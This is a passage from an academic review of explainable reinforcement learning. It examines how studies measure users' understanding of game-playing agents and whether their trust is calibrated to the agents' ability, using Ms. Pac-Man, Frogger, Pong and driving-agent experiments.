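| Naming its goal (Towers and colleagues) | Well above guessing for one goal out of four | No better than guessing |

Some of the disagreement must come from differences between the games, agents and displays, but the tests also require different knowledge. A user who writes that the tank agent maximises its score earns 25 points for the description, but knowing this doesn't help much in predicting which of two forts the agent will choose. For that, the user has to estimate how the agent weighs points now against health later. A user who imitates the agent can predict familiar moves without being able to name its goal.

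Comparing groups cannot show whether the people who describe an agent well also predict it well. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) compared description and prediction person by person, though for algorithms that rank social media posts rather than reinforcement-learning agents. Each of 1,250 people studied a feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They also described how they thought it worked.

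People who described the algorithm completely correctly predicted 97.5 per cent of the rankings, and people whose descriptions were a strong match predicted 90 per cent. Only 133 people gave either kind of description. About 100 others predicted at least 80 per cent correctly, although their descriptions matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. Many of them had found something correlated with the real rule. For example, someone who thinks a feed favours posts with many retweets will usually predict its rankings correctly even if it actually favours likes, because popular posts tend to have plenty of both.

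In this study, people who described the agent well nearly always predicted it well too, but those who predicted well often didn't give a good description. The pattern looks less clear in the tank game, probably because its agent is harder to reduce to one rule. Popowski and colleagues found that people predicted well (85 per cent) only when the algorithm followed a single familiar idea and applied it much as a person would. For the other algorithms, including those that combined several measures, accuracy averaged 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A trained agent that trades several rewards against its own survival is more like these other algorithms.

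Recent studies still use all these tests. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) applies goal naming to language models. Twenty people read four of a model's responses and chose the objective behind them from four descriptions. A language model had written the three wrong options after seeing the same responses, so they should be harder to rule out than goals that lead to obviously different behaviour.

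Some prediction tests demand more than others because they require people to apply an explanation to a new case. One test in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) gave people an explanation of why a team of agents had failed a task on one map, then asked them to predict behaviour on another. People gave significantly more correct answers with the paper's new explanations than with an earlier kind.

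In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) had 50 people infer an action in Ms. Pac-Man from a decision tree that imitates the trained network. In one tree, readers check whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, then whether feature 7 is at most 1.97, and so on until they reach an action. The features come from inside a neural network and have no names. The researchers scored people's answers against the tree's output, so a participant could get every answer right without knowing whether the agent chases ghosts or runs from them.

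## What it means for trust to fit an agent's ability

A user who understands what an agent is trying to do still has to decide how much to rely on it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, begin their review with cases where people got this wrong. Pilots trusted an autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, however, rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

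### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, meaning they have something to lose. Someone with nothing to lose who watches clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man can form an opinion of the agent, but by this definition does not yet trust or distrust it.

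*Trustworthiness* is a property of the agent. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) ties it to a "contract", which is whatever the user expects the system to do. The system is trustworthy if it can do that. The power pill agent may be trustworthy for collecting power pills but not for getting a high score, so "Do you trust this agent?" has no single right answer until the researcher names the task.

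*Reliance* is what the user does, such as whether they let the agent play or take over. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that links belief to behaviour. Beliefs about the agent shape the user's trust, trust shapes what the user intends to do, and circumstances affect whether the user does it. Reliance is therefore imperfect evidence of trust. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may prefer to work by hand because they are confident in their own skill.

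Lee and See group the beliefs that support trust into performance, process and purpose. For a game-playing agent, these would cover how well it has played, whether its way of choosing moves suits the situation, and what its designers built it to do. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. For example, a viewer who trusts an agent only because it won in every clip has little reason to keep trusting it after it loses.

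### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is appropriate when it matches what the agent can do. Lee and See distinguish three aspects of this match.

*Calibration* is the match between a user's trust and an agent's ability. *Overtrust* is trust that exceeds the agent's ability, and may lead people to use the agent when they shouldn't. *Undertrust* is trust that falls short of the agent's ability, and may lead people to reject a useful agent. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", but Jacovi and colleagues use that word for a belief that the system may act against the person's interests. A user can underestimate a good agent without believing it may act against them.

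*Resolution* is how much trust changes when ability changes. If one agent is far better than another but a user trusts them almost equally, the user's trust has poor resolution.

*Specificity* is how closely trust follows the agent's separate abilities and current situation. A user might trust an agent to collect pills but not to escape from ghosts, or trust it less when ghosts have cornered it.

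Trust can fit an agent's ability in one of these aspects but not in another. Suppose one agent completes 60 per cent of its episodes without losing a life and another completes 80 per cent. Three users say how often they expect each agent to succeed.

| User | Weaker agent (60%) | Stronger agent (80%) | Calibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 80% | Good | Good |
| Ben | 75% | 95% | 15 points too high for both | Good |
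| Cleo | 70% | 70% | 10 points too high, then 10 too low | None |

Cleo's average expectation equals the agents' average success rate, so a study that pooled the two agents would wrongly find Cleo perfectly calibrated. Cleo's estimates are also closer to the truth than Ben's, even though Cleo cannot tell the agents apart.

Which mistake is worse depends on the decision. If the users have to choose one agent, Ana and Ben pick the stronger one and succeed 80 per cent of the time. Cleo has to guess and succeeds 70 per cent of the time on average. We therefore cannot detect Ben's overtrust from a choice between agents, because he chooses the same one as Ana.

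Now suppose that each user can play instead of the agent and succeeds in 72 per cent of episodes. Ana plays in place of the weaker agent, keeps the stronger one, and averages 76 per cent across the two. Cleo expects only 70 per cent from either agent, so she always plays herself and gets 72 per cent. Ben expects both agents to do better than 72 per cent, so he lets them play every episode and averages 70 per cent, the lowest of the three.

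The table cannot show specificity, because each user gives only one number per agent. Suppose a quarter of the mazes have dead ends, and the stronger agent succeeds in 50 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the open ones. Ana's estimate of 80 per cent matches the agent's overall success rate, but it is too low for open mazes and too high for mazes with dead ends. If Ana knew the difference and took over in the mazes with dead ends, the overall success rate would rise from 80 to 85.5 per cent.

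Jacovi and colleagues make a similar point with a classifier that is right only half the time. If an explanation reveals which cases the classifier tends to get right, people can rely on it for those cases, although its accuracy has not changed. Explanations can probably help most with specificity, since someone can simply tell users an agent's average success rate.

### What trust questionnaires measure

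Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate statements. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, traces many current questionnaires to a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Its items range from whether the system is deceptive to whether it is reliable. Hoffman and colleagues adapted items from this and other scales into an eight-item version for explainable AI. Users rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with statements about whether they feel confident in the system, find it predictable and are wary of it.

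A higher score means more trust, which is not always better. One of Hoffman and colleagues' statements is that the user can count on the system to be correct all the time. Someone who knows that an agent fails in 40 per cent of episodes should strongly disagree, and should probably be wary of the agent too, so an accurate view of a weak agent produces a low score.

An average score of 3.8 out of 5 on the scale also does not correspond to any particular success rate, so nobody can tell from the score alone whether it is too high. Some items measure predictability or enjoyment rather than ability. An agent that loses in the same way every time is highly predictable, and a user may enjoy working with an agent that plays badly.

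Miller concludes that if one explanation method produces more trust than another, the result is meaningless unless researchers know how trustworthy the system is. A good explanation should lower trust in a system that is worse than the user thought. Miller therefore wants researchers to vary the system's ability and measure trust at each level.

A general readiness to trust machines also does not imply overtrust. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of automation complacency detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for people who scored low. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

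Miller still sees a use for questionnaires alongside measures of reliance, because people's ratings often do not match their behavior. Researchers would want to know if an explanation made users rely on an agent more even though they felt they didn't trust it.

### Trust ratings without a measure of ability

Recent studies of reinforcement-learning agents still report trust ratings on their own. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to work out why a simulated robot failed to make coffee. The robot had learned its task in a game world that never changed, and the researchers then removed, moved or blocked an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of each failure. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw images of counterfactual states, in which the agent would have chosen the right action.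 The researchers based these images on the agent's *world model*, its learned prediction of how its surroundings change when it acts.

The explanation group identified the cause of failure in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent in the control group. The explanation group also gave higher ratings on Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale (p ≈ 0.034). Singh and colleagues had predicted this increase in trust and counted it as a benefit.

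However, both groups saw the same agents, which Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained to be brittle and which failed in all four scenarios. If participants took the failures as typical, the explanations increased their trust in agents that deserved very little of it.

A more charitable reading is that people who saw why the robot failed could reasonably conclude that it would work in an unchanged kitchen, while people who didn't see why may have thought it useless. In that case the explanations made trust more specific. The study can't show which reading is right, because the questionnaire asked about the system as a whole and the researchers did not compare the answers with the agents' success rate in either kind of kitchen. Adding agents that could cope with moved objects would have helped, because explanations that improve calibration should make people trust those agents more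 than the brittle ones.

Qian and colleagues describe a "Trust Calibration Task" in which people watch clips of the original Ms. Pac-Man agent and of a simpler policy that imitates it, then rate their trust in each from 1 to 5. In their reported experiment, however, each of the 50 participants rated only a decision-tree policy, once, after using it to work out four actions, so the ratings cannot show whether trust follows ability. The highest rating means "I would fully rely on this model's decisions with strong confidence", which would be overtrust if the policy often fails.

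The researchers had measurements of ability that they could have used to test participants' trust. For two of the three agents, the tree earned almost the same game score as the network it imitated, while a policy based on linear regression earned 64 per cent of one network's score and 42 per cent of the other's. The third agent always took the same action, so any imitation of it was perfect. Participants could have watched the tree and the linear policy play and rated their trust in each. If they trusted the linear policy less, their trust would have had at least some resolution. Comparing the tree with the original network would have been less informative, because someone who gives every agent the same rating would appear to be right.

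The eight expert players in *CausalXRL* gave high trust ratings, but the study again didn't compare these ratings with the agent's ability. The players also answered questions about what would happen next in the game, and got eight out of eight right with the new explanations and four out of eight without them. This somewhat supports their feeling that they could predict the agent, though the numbers are tiny.

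### Measures that compare trust with ability

The most direct method is to ask users for a number researchers can check, such as how many of the next 100 episodes the agent will complete without losing a life. The gap between the user's estimate and the actual success rate measures calibration. To measure resolution, researchers can divide the difference between a user's estimates for two agents by the actual difference. With an actual difference of 20 points, Ben scores 1 because his estimates also differ by 20, and Cleo scores 0 because her estimates are the same. Separate questions about open mazes and mazes with dead ends would measure specificity.

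The agent's measured success rate is also an estimate. If an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 test episodes, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. Running 1,000 episodes reduces it to about 2.5 points and usually takes little compute for a game-playing agent.

Researchers also have to decide which cases define the agent's ability. In *Measuring Perceived Trust in XAI-Assisted Decision-Making by Eliciting a Mental Model* (2023), Abbaspour Onari, Grau and colleagues tested a program that diagnosed COVID-19 from blood samples with 98 per cent accuracy. They showed doctors four patients, and the program was wrong about two of them. A doctor who learned all four outcomes and concluded that the program was right half the time would be well calibrated to the sample but would badly underestimate the program's overall accuracy.

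Another method is to count *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the agent's decision when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Suppose an agent is right in 80 of 100 cases and a user responds as follows:

| | Agent is right | Agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 75 (correct acceptances) | 12 (overreliance) |
| User overrides | 5 (underreliance) | 8 (correct overrides) |

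The user responds appropriately in 83 cases, only three more than if they had accepted every decision. Reporting the two columns separately is more informative, because it shows that this user accepts 94 per cent of the agent's right decisions but overrides only 40 per cent of its wrong ones.

This works best when each decision has a known correct answer. A single move in Ms. Pac-Man often has none, because its effect on the score may appear only much later. Researchers can evaluate whole episodes instead, or continue the game many times from the same screen with and without the user's override. The second approach also shows whether the user's move was better than the agent's, which matters because a user may replace a bad move with a worse one.

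Miller also discusses a ratio that Schmidt and Biessmann proposed in 2019:

trust = I(user's answers, agent's answers) / I(user's answers, correct answers)

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one set of answers from another. A ratio above 1 is supposed to indicate overtrust, a ratio below 1 undertrust, and a ratio of exactly 1 perfect calibration. Miller objects that the ratio measures agreement with the agent, not reliance on it.

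A more serious problem is that the ratio can classify a user with perfect reliance as seriously distrustful. For example, an agent might be right 80 per cent of the time on questions with two equally common answers, while a user accepts every right answer and corrects every wrong one. The user's answers are all correct, so the bottom of the ratio is 1 bit, but the agent's mistakes reduce the top to about 0.28 bits. The ratio is therefore about 0.28, which counts as serious distrust. Counting correct acceptances and correct overrides avoids this mistake.

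### Trust that is right by luck

Suppose a fourth user, Dan, assumes that any game-playing program succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and happens to meet only the stronger agent. Dan's trust is perfectly calibrated, but only by chance, because he would have trusted any other game-playing agent just as much.

Jacovi and colleagues consider trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing what the system can do would change the trust. They give the example of someone who trusts an AI system because it has a polished interface. This trust will often turn out to be right, because well-funded systems tend to have both good interfaces and good models. But it is *unwarranted*, because the user would trust the system just as much if the model got worse behind the same interface.

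Dan's trust is still appropriate by Lee and See's definition because it matches the agent's ability. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also accepts that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, though it expects warranted trust to be mostly appropriate.

Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring users' trust, changing the system's real ability, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. With a game-playing agent, researchers could make some of its moves random and show users new clips in the same format. Otherwise, users who see smoother video of the stronger agent may rank the agents correctly because of the video rather than the play.

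Dan would fail this test, but Ben could pass it. Ben's trust rises by 20 points when the agent's success rate rises by 20, so ability affects his trust, but his trust is always 15 points too high. Jacovi and colleagues note that some researchers call warranted trust "calibrated", but a study has to check both the level of trust and whether it responds to ability.

Dan's luck does no harm as long as the agent stays the same. If its developers retrain it and its success rate falls to 60 per cent, Dan will still expect 80.

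## Testing trust by asking users to choose between agents

Several studies of game-playing agents test trust with the agent comparison task, in which users watch two agents and choose the one they would let play for them, instead of estimating each agent's success rate. Amir and Amir used the task in 2018 to evaluate HIGHLIGHTS, and Huber and colleagues used it in 2021 to measure appropriate trust.

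### The task step by step

In the 2021 study, participants did the following for each of the three pairs of Ms. Pac-Man agents, in random order:

1. They watched one summary of each agent, with the game score masked.
2. They chose the agent they would like to play on their behalf.
3. They rated their confidence in the choice and explained it in writing.

Each correct choice added 10 cents to a base payment of $4. The correct agent was the one with the higher average game score over the 10,000 recorded steps from which the researchers took the clips.

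### From a choice to trust

Huber and colleagues did not ask participants how much they trusted the agents. They argue that the choice shows which agent people "consider more reliable and qualified for the task". For a correct choice to show appropriate trust, four premises have to hold:

1. Participants choose the agent they expect to do better.
2. They trust that agent more than the other one.
3. The agent with the higher score deserves more trust.
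4. Trust is appropriate if the user trusts the better agent more.

The bonus supports the first premise because it gives participants a reason to ignore which agent they like. But they have to choose even if they have no opinion. The coder who sorted their written reasons needed a separate category for people who said they couldn't decide and had guessed.

The second premise is weaker. The chosen agent never plays for the participant, who earns a 10-cent bonus only for picking the agent that scored more. Participants are therefore answering a factual question, whereas trust in Lee and See's sense requires a person to have something to lose. A user may also expect more points from one agent but prefer to depend on the other. Suppose one agent scores 8,000 points in half its games and nothing in the rest, while another always scores 3,000. The first averages 4,000, but someone who needs a decent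 result from a single game should rely on the second.

The third premise holds only if the user wants what the score measures. The fourth is false, because the task tests only how users rank the agents. Someone like Ben, who overestimated both agents by 15 points, can get a perfect score, and so can a user who thinks both are hopeless but one is slightly better. The task therefore tests part of resolution but not calibration, and users can't reject both agents.

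### What a score out of three is worth

Someone who guesses on all three pairs gets 1.5 right on average. They get at least two right half the time and all three right one time in eight, so a score of 2 is almost no evidence about an individual. Group averages are more informative, because a group of 33 guessers, the usual size in the 2021 study, would nearly always average between 1.2 and 1.8.

Participants can also contradict themselves. Suppose the true order from best to worst is A, B, C, and someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This person has no consistent ranking of the agents but still scores 2 out of 3. Researchers could easily count and report such circular choices.

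The score also counts every mistake equally. Amir and Amir's three agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points a game. A user who prefers the weakest agent to the middle one has chosen an agent that averages 470 fewer points, and one who prefers the middle agent to the best has chosen an agent that averages 1,094 fewer. If neither user makes another mistake, both score 2 out of 3.

### Points or survival

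Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, point out that often no agent is clearly better, because users want different things. Some people want a self-driving car that puts safety far above everything else, while others would accept a little more risk to arrive sooner.

In Ms. Pac-Man, a user who cares about survival may rightly choose an agent that avoids all ghosts, but a researcher who judges agents by points will mark that choice wrong. To prevent this, researchers need to tell participants which goal counts or ask them to choose separately for each goal.

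Users also benefit from knowing whether two agents differ in skill or in preference. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes a way to find differences in preference by selecting situations in which the agents are confident in different actions, but both predict, and then achieve, about equally good results. Neither agent has made a mistake in these situations, so users can choose whichever they prefer.

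When each user has their own goal, researchers may have no correct answer to compare the user's choice with. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), 16 people who use AI coding agents ranked several agents, then read simulated replays of their own past sessions with three of them. Afterwards, 14 changed their ranking and 10 changed their first choice. The study had no measure of how well each agent served each user, so it can't show whether the new rankings were better.

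### Agents of three quality levels

Amir and Amir avoided most of this problem by training their three agents on the same rewards for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. In their first experiment, 40 people each made nine choices, one for each combination of three pairs of agents and three kinds of summary. The summaries showed HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips or the first clips of the agent's play.

With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high as with the first clips and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. For example, if users chose correctly 60 per cent of the time with random clips, they would choose correctly 78 per cent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

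HIGHLIGHTS had a significant advantage over random clips only when people chose between the middle and best agents. The two weaker agents played so similarly that the choice was hard with any summary, and the weakest and best differed so much that random clips were enough. A second experiment with 48 people replaced the first clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version that avoids near-copies. HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips on every pair, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did even better on the hardest pair.

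The reasons participants wrote for their choices show how much could depend on a single clip. For the hardest pair of agents, people who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries often mentioned that a ghost caught the weaker agent in one of its clips. That clip suggested the right choice, but a good agent also gets caught sometimes, and a clip of that would have been misleading. Amir and Amir suggest telling users how common each situation is, so that they don't give one event too much weight.

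Other people noticed how much of the maze an agent had already cleared. This is visible even when the score is hidden, and it may reflect only how late in the game the clip comes. A person who relies on it can choose correctly without judging the agent's decisions.

Choosing well also requires some knowledge of the game. People who saw the first clips were especially bad at telling the weakest agent from the best, which should have been the easiest pair. Many said the best agent took risks, and one predicted that its "risky turns" would end its game first. A viewer who doesn't know how close Ms. Pac-Man can safely get to a ghost may think a skilled agent is reckless. The tutorial and quiz taught participants the rules, but not what good play looks like.

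People's confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. For the middle and best agents, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were about equally confident with both. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers find a short summary sufficient because they do not know what it leaves out.

### Showing where two agents disagree

HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips for each agent separately, so two good agents may appear in the same kind of situation and do the same thing. Amitai and Amir therefore wrote an algorithm that looks for disagreements. One agent plays while the program keeps checking what the other would do. When they differ, the program lets the second agent continue alone for a few steps, then returns to the first. It rates the disagreement by comparing where the two agents end up:

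Importance = | V(last state of agent 1) − V(last state of agent 2) |

V is the sum of both agents' estimates of a state's value, each rescaled from 0 to 1. Suppose the agents value the first end state at 0.9 and 0.8, and the second at 0.3 and 0.4. The importance is then 1.7 − 0.7 = 1. If the agents only pass a car on different sides and end up equally well placed, the importance is close to 0.

The study tested the summaries on 74 people, using three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river. The agents averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries struggled to pick the better agent, and some thought the best one was "indecisive", probably because one clip showed it leaping back and forth between logs. People who saw summaries of the agents' disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs, but were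 no more confident or satisfied.

Part of this improvement may come from the display, because the disagreement videos showed both agents on one screen and the HIGHLIGHTS videos showed them separately. Each agent's score is also an average of only ten games, which may be too few to establish that the agent with 55,000 points is better than the one with 50,000.

Disagreement summaries suit the comparison task well, but they share its limitation. They show which agent makes the better move when the two differ, not how well either plays the rest of the time. A user could learn to choose correctly on every pair without knowing whether the chosen agent usually gets across the road.

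### An agent that relied on a hint

Sometimes users cannot choose well by watching the agents play, however good the clips are. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* describes two agents trained to imitate an expert at Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. For one agent, the researchers added a row of pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most likely move. For the control agent, they filled the same pixels with random values, so it had to learn from the game itself. Both agents played at least as well as people do, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour.

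They asked 31 students which agent had the more robust strategy, first after ordinary videos and then after the same videos with saliency maps.

| | Can't tell | Agent with the hint | Control agent (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 5 | 15 | 11 |
| Video with saliency map | 5 | 8 | 18 |

With the maps, about two-thirds of the students also recognised that the first agent mainly used the hint. Most of them had earlier thought it watched the ball.

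In this test, students judge the agents' robustness instead of their points, so it covers a reason for distrust that the game score doesn't reflect. An agent that depends on the hint is likely to fail when the hint disappears, however well it plays now. The "can't tell" option is also useful because it was the correct answer after the first videos, when nobody could tell, yet only five students chose it.

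The evidence that the maps helped is modest. Everyone saw the videos without maps first, so some students may have changed their answer because they were asked again. The 26 who chose an agent after seeing the maps split 18 to 8, and guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 13.

### Judging what each agent can and cannot do

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, asked participants to do more than choose between agents. They trained three Frogger agents with different limitations and called them "players" so that participants would think they were human.

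| Agent | What makes it different | Average level reached | Lives lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | Sees cars at the best distance for the task | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| High-vision | Sees cars from too far away, so it is overcautious | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Fear-water | Loses 10,000 instead of 200 for dying in the river | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Participants judged where each agent spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The researchers compared 77 people's answers with the agents' results over 2,000 games. They also compared 11 kinds of summary, each showing different moments, such as common situations, rare ones or those the agent rated worst.

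For eight of the 11 kinds of summary, people's ratings of how far the agents could get roughly matched the agents' relative results. But a summary could work for one question and fail for another. Clips of common situations gave the best match on which agents could reach advanced levels and the worst on which needed help. Clips of only the worst moments made the best agent look weaker than it was. Showing one clip of every type did not solve the problem, and it left people least confident.

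Judgments of each agent on its own seemed much less accurate, particularly for the fear-water agent. Sequeira and Gervasio measured the distance between ratings and results on a scale from 0 to 1, and for this agent it was 0.98 or 0.99 with every kind of summary. But the measure compares the spread of the two sets of numbers as well as their averages. The fear-water agent lost all three lives in every game and almost never got past the first level, so its results had almost no spread. People's ratings always vary somewhat, so the distance would have been close to 1 even if their average rating had been exactly right.

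The question about practice has a similar flaw. The researchers explain that the fear-water agent's problem is that it won't jump onto the logs in the river. But they based the correct answer on the number of deaths in each part of the screen, and this agent never died in the river because it never entered it. A participant who understood the agent perfectly and answered "the river" would therefore be marked wrong.

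### Deploying an agent and taking over

A supervisor often has one agent, not two, and has to decide whether to use it and when to step in. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, tested these decisions directly. They call a state critical for an agent if choosing at random there would be much worse than choosing the best action:

Highest Q-value in s − average Q-value in s > a chosen threshold

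This resembles the HIGHLIGHTS formulas. For the two invented Ms. Pac-Man states used earlier to compare those formulas, it gives 58 for the escape from a ghost and 41 for the quiet junction. The escape correctly ranks higher, but the badly estimated "up-right" action still makes the junction look more important than it is.

The user first looks at the agent's critical states and decides whether to deploy it. A self-driving car that considers it critical to stop at an empty crossing has misunderstood something, and so has one that does the wrong thing at a red light. If the user does deploy the agent, there are three cases:

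- If the user doesn't think a situation is critical, they can leave the agent alone.
- If both the user and the agent treat it as critical, and the user has seen the agent handle such situations well, they can trust it.
- If the user thinks it is critical but the agent does not, they should take control.

The third case is the hardest because the user has to notice that something was missing from the examples. It may be missing simply because the researchers could include only ten states.

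In the first experiment, 72 people judged agents playing Pong, a simple tennis game. Huang and colleagues invented the sets of critical states so that each contained at most one kind of error. One group saw no states and read only that the agent won 95 per cent of its games. People who saw a wrong action trusted the agent much less and were less willing to deploy it (p < 0.0001). A missing or unnecessary critical state made no significant difference to trust or willingness to deploy. Almost half of the people whose examples contained no errors would still have taken control in situations like those they had just seen the agent handle correctly.

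In the second experiment, 60 people judged two trained driving agents, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations. For both agents, each person saw either critical states, random states or a minute of ordinary driving. Only those who saw critical states said they would take control significantly more often from the worse agent (p = 0.001). They also rated their trust in the worse agent lower, but that difference was not significant.

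Participants judged each agent separately in particular situations, so this task could have revealed overtrust in both agents. But Huang and colleagues defined appropriate trust as trusting the better agent more, which again tests only whether people rank the agents correctly. People who saw critical states were also less inclined to take control from either agent. The researchers count this as building trust, yet the better agent crashed once every 700 time steps and the worse one once every 640. Some of those crashes were unavoidable, so to find out whether people left the agents alone too often, the researchers would have had to check whether taking over would have prevented a crash in each situation.

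### Judging whether an update helped

Users of an agent that learns from feedback also face a choice between the agent they have and an updated one. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this choice in *Assessing Policy Updates*, with 280 people and an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. The researchers fixed the value of each ball and told participants what it was, so everyone had the same goal.

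In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. The system then picked, from a small set of agents trained in advance, the one that agreed best with all the corrections so far. Participants knew that an update could make the agent worse. What they saw next depended on their group:

| Group | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Control | A notice that the agent had changed, with no choice |
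| Same | Old and new agents side by side on the board they had just corrected |
| Random | Both agents on a board drawn at random |
| Salient contrast | Both agents on the board where their scores differed most |

Participants outside the control group then accepted or rejected the update. Solomon and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the chosen agent scored better on average over 18 boards.

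The salient-contrast group chose correctly most often, mainly because it was better at spotting updates that made the agent worse overall. People in this group rejected 72.7 per cent of those updates, compared with 42.0 per cent in the group that saw only the board they had corrected. The same-board group was better at judging whether the agent had improved on that board, but an agent can improve there and get worse elsewhere.

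Despite this difference, the two groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations, and people who saw the same board felt more strongly that they could see how their feedback had changed the agent.

The winning method finds the board where the agents' scores differ most, so it must already have a way to score the agents by the user's own values. A system that had this could compare the agents' average scores and reject harmful updates without asking the user. The result shows that well-chosen contrasts help people, but in practice a designer would have to find them without knowing exactly what the user wants.

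At the end of the study, participants chose whether they or the agent would play the next round, and their bonus depended on the score. This improves on the usual comparison task because the chosen player actually plays and users can reject the agent. People in the salient-contrast group delegated most often, but the difference was significant only compared with the random group (p = 0.02), not the same-board group (p = 0.068) or the control group (p = 0.078), even though the tests were one-sided. The salient-contrast group was also the only one in which people who delegated had better agents than people who did not.

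That last result suggests that their trust responded to the agent's ability, but it doesn't show that the agent would have outscored them and so that they were right to delegate. Participants in every group rated the agent somewhat worse than themselves on average, and the researchers had deliberately made its mistakes easy to spot. If those ratings were accurate, many of the people who delegated would have earned more by playing themselves. Everyone had played three practice games by hand, so the researchers could have checked this at least roughly by comparing those scores with the agent's.

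## Whether better understanding leads to better-placed trust

A choice between agents is a limited measure of trust, but researchers can compare it with a measure of the same people's understanding. This lets them test the third premise of Hoffman and colleagues' chain, that a good mental model leads people to trust a system as far as its abilities warrant. Huber and colleagues ran this test twice with Ms. Pac-Man agents. Better clips improved both participants' understanding and their choice of agent in the 2021 study, but counterfactual states improved only their understanding in the 2023 study.

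### Clips that helped with both tasks

In the 2021 study, Huber and colleagues divided their 133 participants into four groups. Two groups watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and two watched clips drawn at random from the agents' play. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps. A single random set might be very good or very bad, so the researchers made ten sets of random clips and gave each participant one.

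Participants analysed the three agents, then chose between them in pairs. The object score in the table is the sum of the points for naming what mattered to each agent. Satisfaction is the average rating, out of 5, that participants gave the videos after analysing the agents.

| What participants saw | Object score | Correct choices (of 3) | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 1.63 | 3.17 |
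| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 2.50 | 2.10 | 3.63 |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 0.73 | 1.95 | 3.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with saliency maps | 2.55 | 2.13 | 3.52 |

The choice of clips had a clear effect on object scores, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). If ties count as half, a random member of the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group would outscore a random member of the other group 67 per cent of the time without maps and 79 per cent with them.

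The effect on choices was weaker. Without maps, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips chose correctly more often (p = 0.014), but with maps the difference was small and not significant (p = 0.18). People who saw only random clips did not reliably do better than guessing, which would give 1.5 correct choices.

This pattern fits the premise, but it would also appear if the clips had helped with each task separately. Suppose a clip shows an agent eating a power pill and then catching three blue ghosts for 1,400 points. Seeing what the agent pursues helps the viewer with the object list, and seeing the points helps with the choice. The viewer could pick that agent because of the points without understanding its strategy.

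### What saliency maps added

The maps did not significantly improve either score. People seem to have learned different things from the maps than from the clips. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips named the agents' goals more often, while those who saw maps more often noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, written descriptions scored 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.088).

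The results from the two groups with random clips are harder to reconcile with the premise that better understanding leads to better-placed trust. The group that also had maps scored lower on objects than the group without them (0.73 against 1.50) but made more correct choices (1.95 against 1.63). The published p-values, 0.965 for the object score and 0.062 for correct choices, come from one-sided tests for an improvement, so the 0.965 points to a drop. Neither difference is firmly established, but if people chose better because they understood more, the two scores should have moved in the same direction.

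Huber and colleagues take the rise in correct choices as a sign that the maps contain useful information for judging agents. They may be right, since the object list covers only a small part of what someone could learn from a map. But people can draw the wrong conclusion from a map. In pilot studies, some participants thought an agent was good when its attention was spread over different areas, because they inferred that it was considering more information. In fact, its attention was spread out because it had not yet learned which areas mattered.

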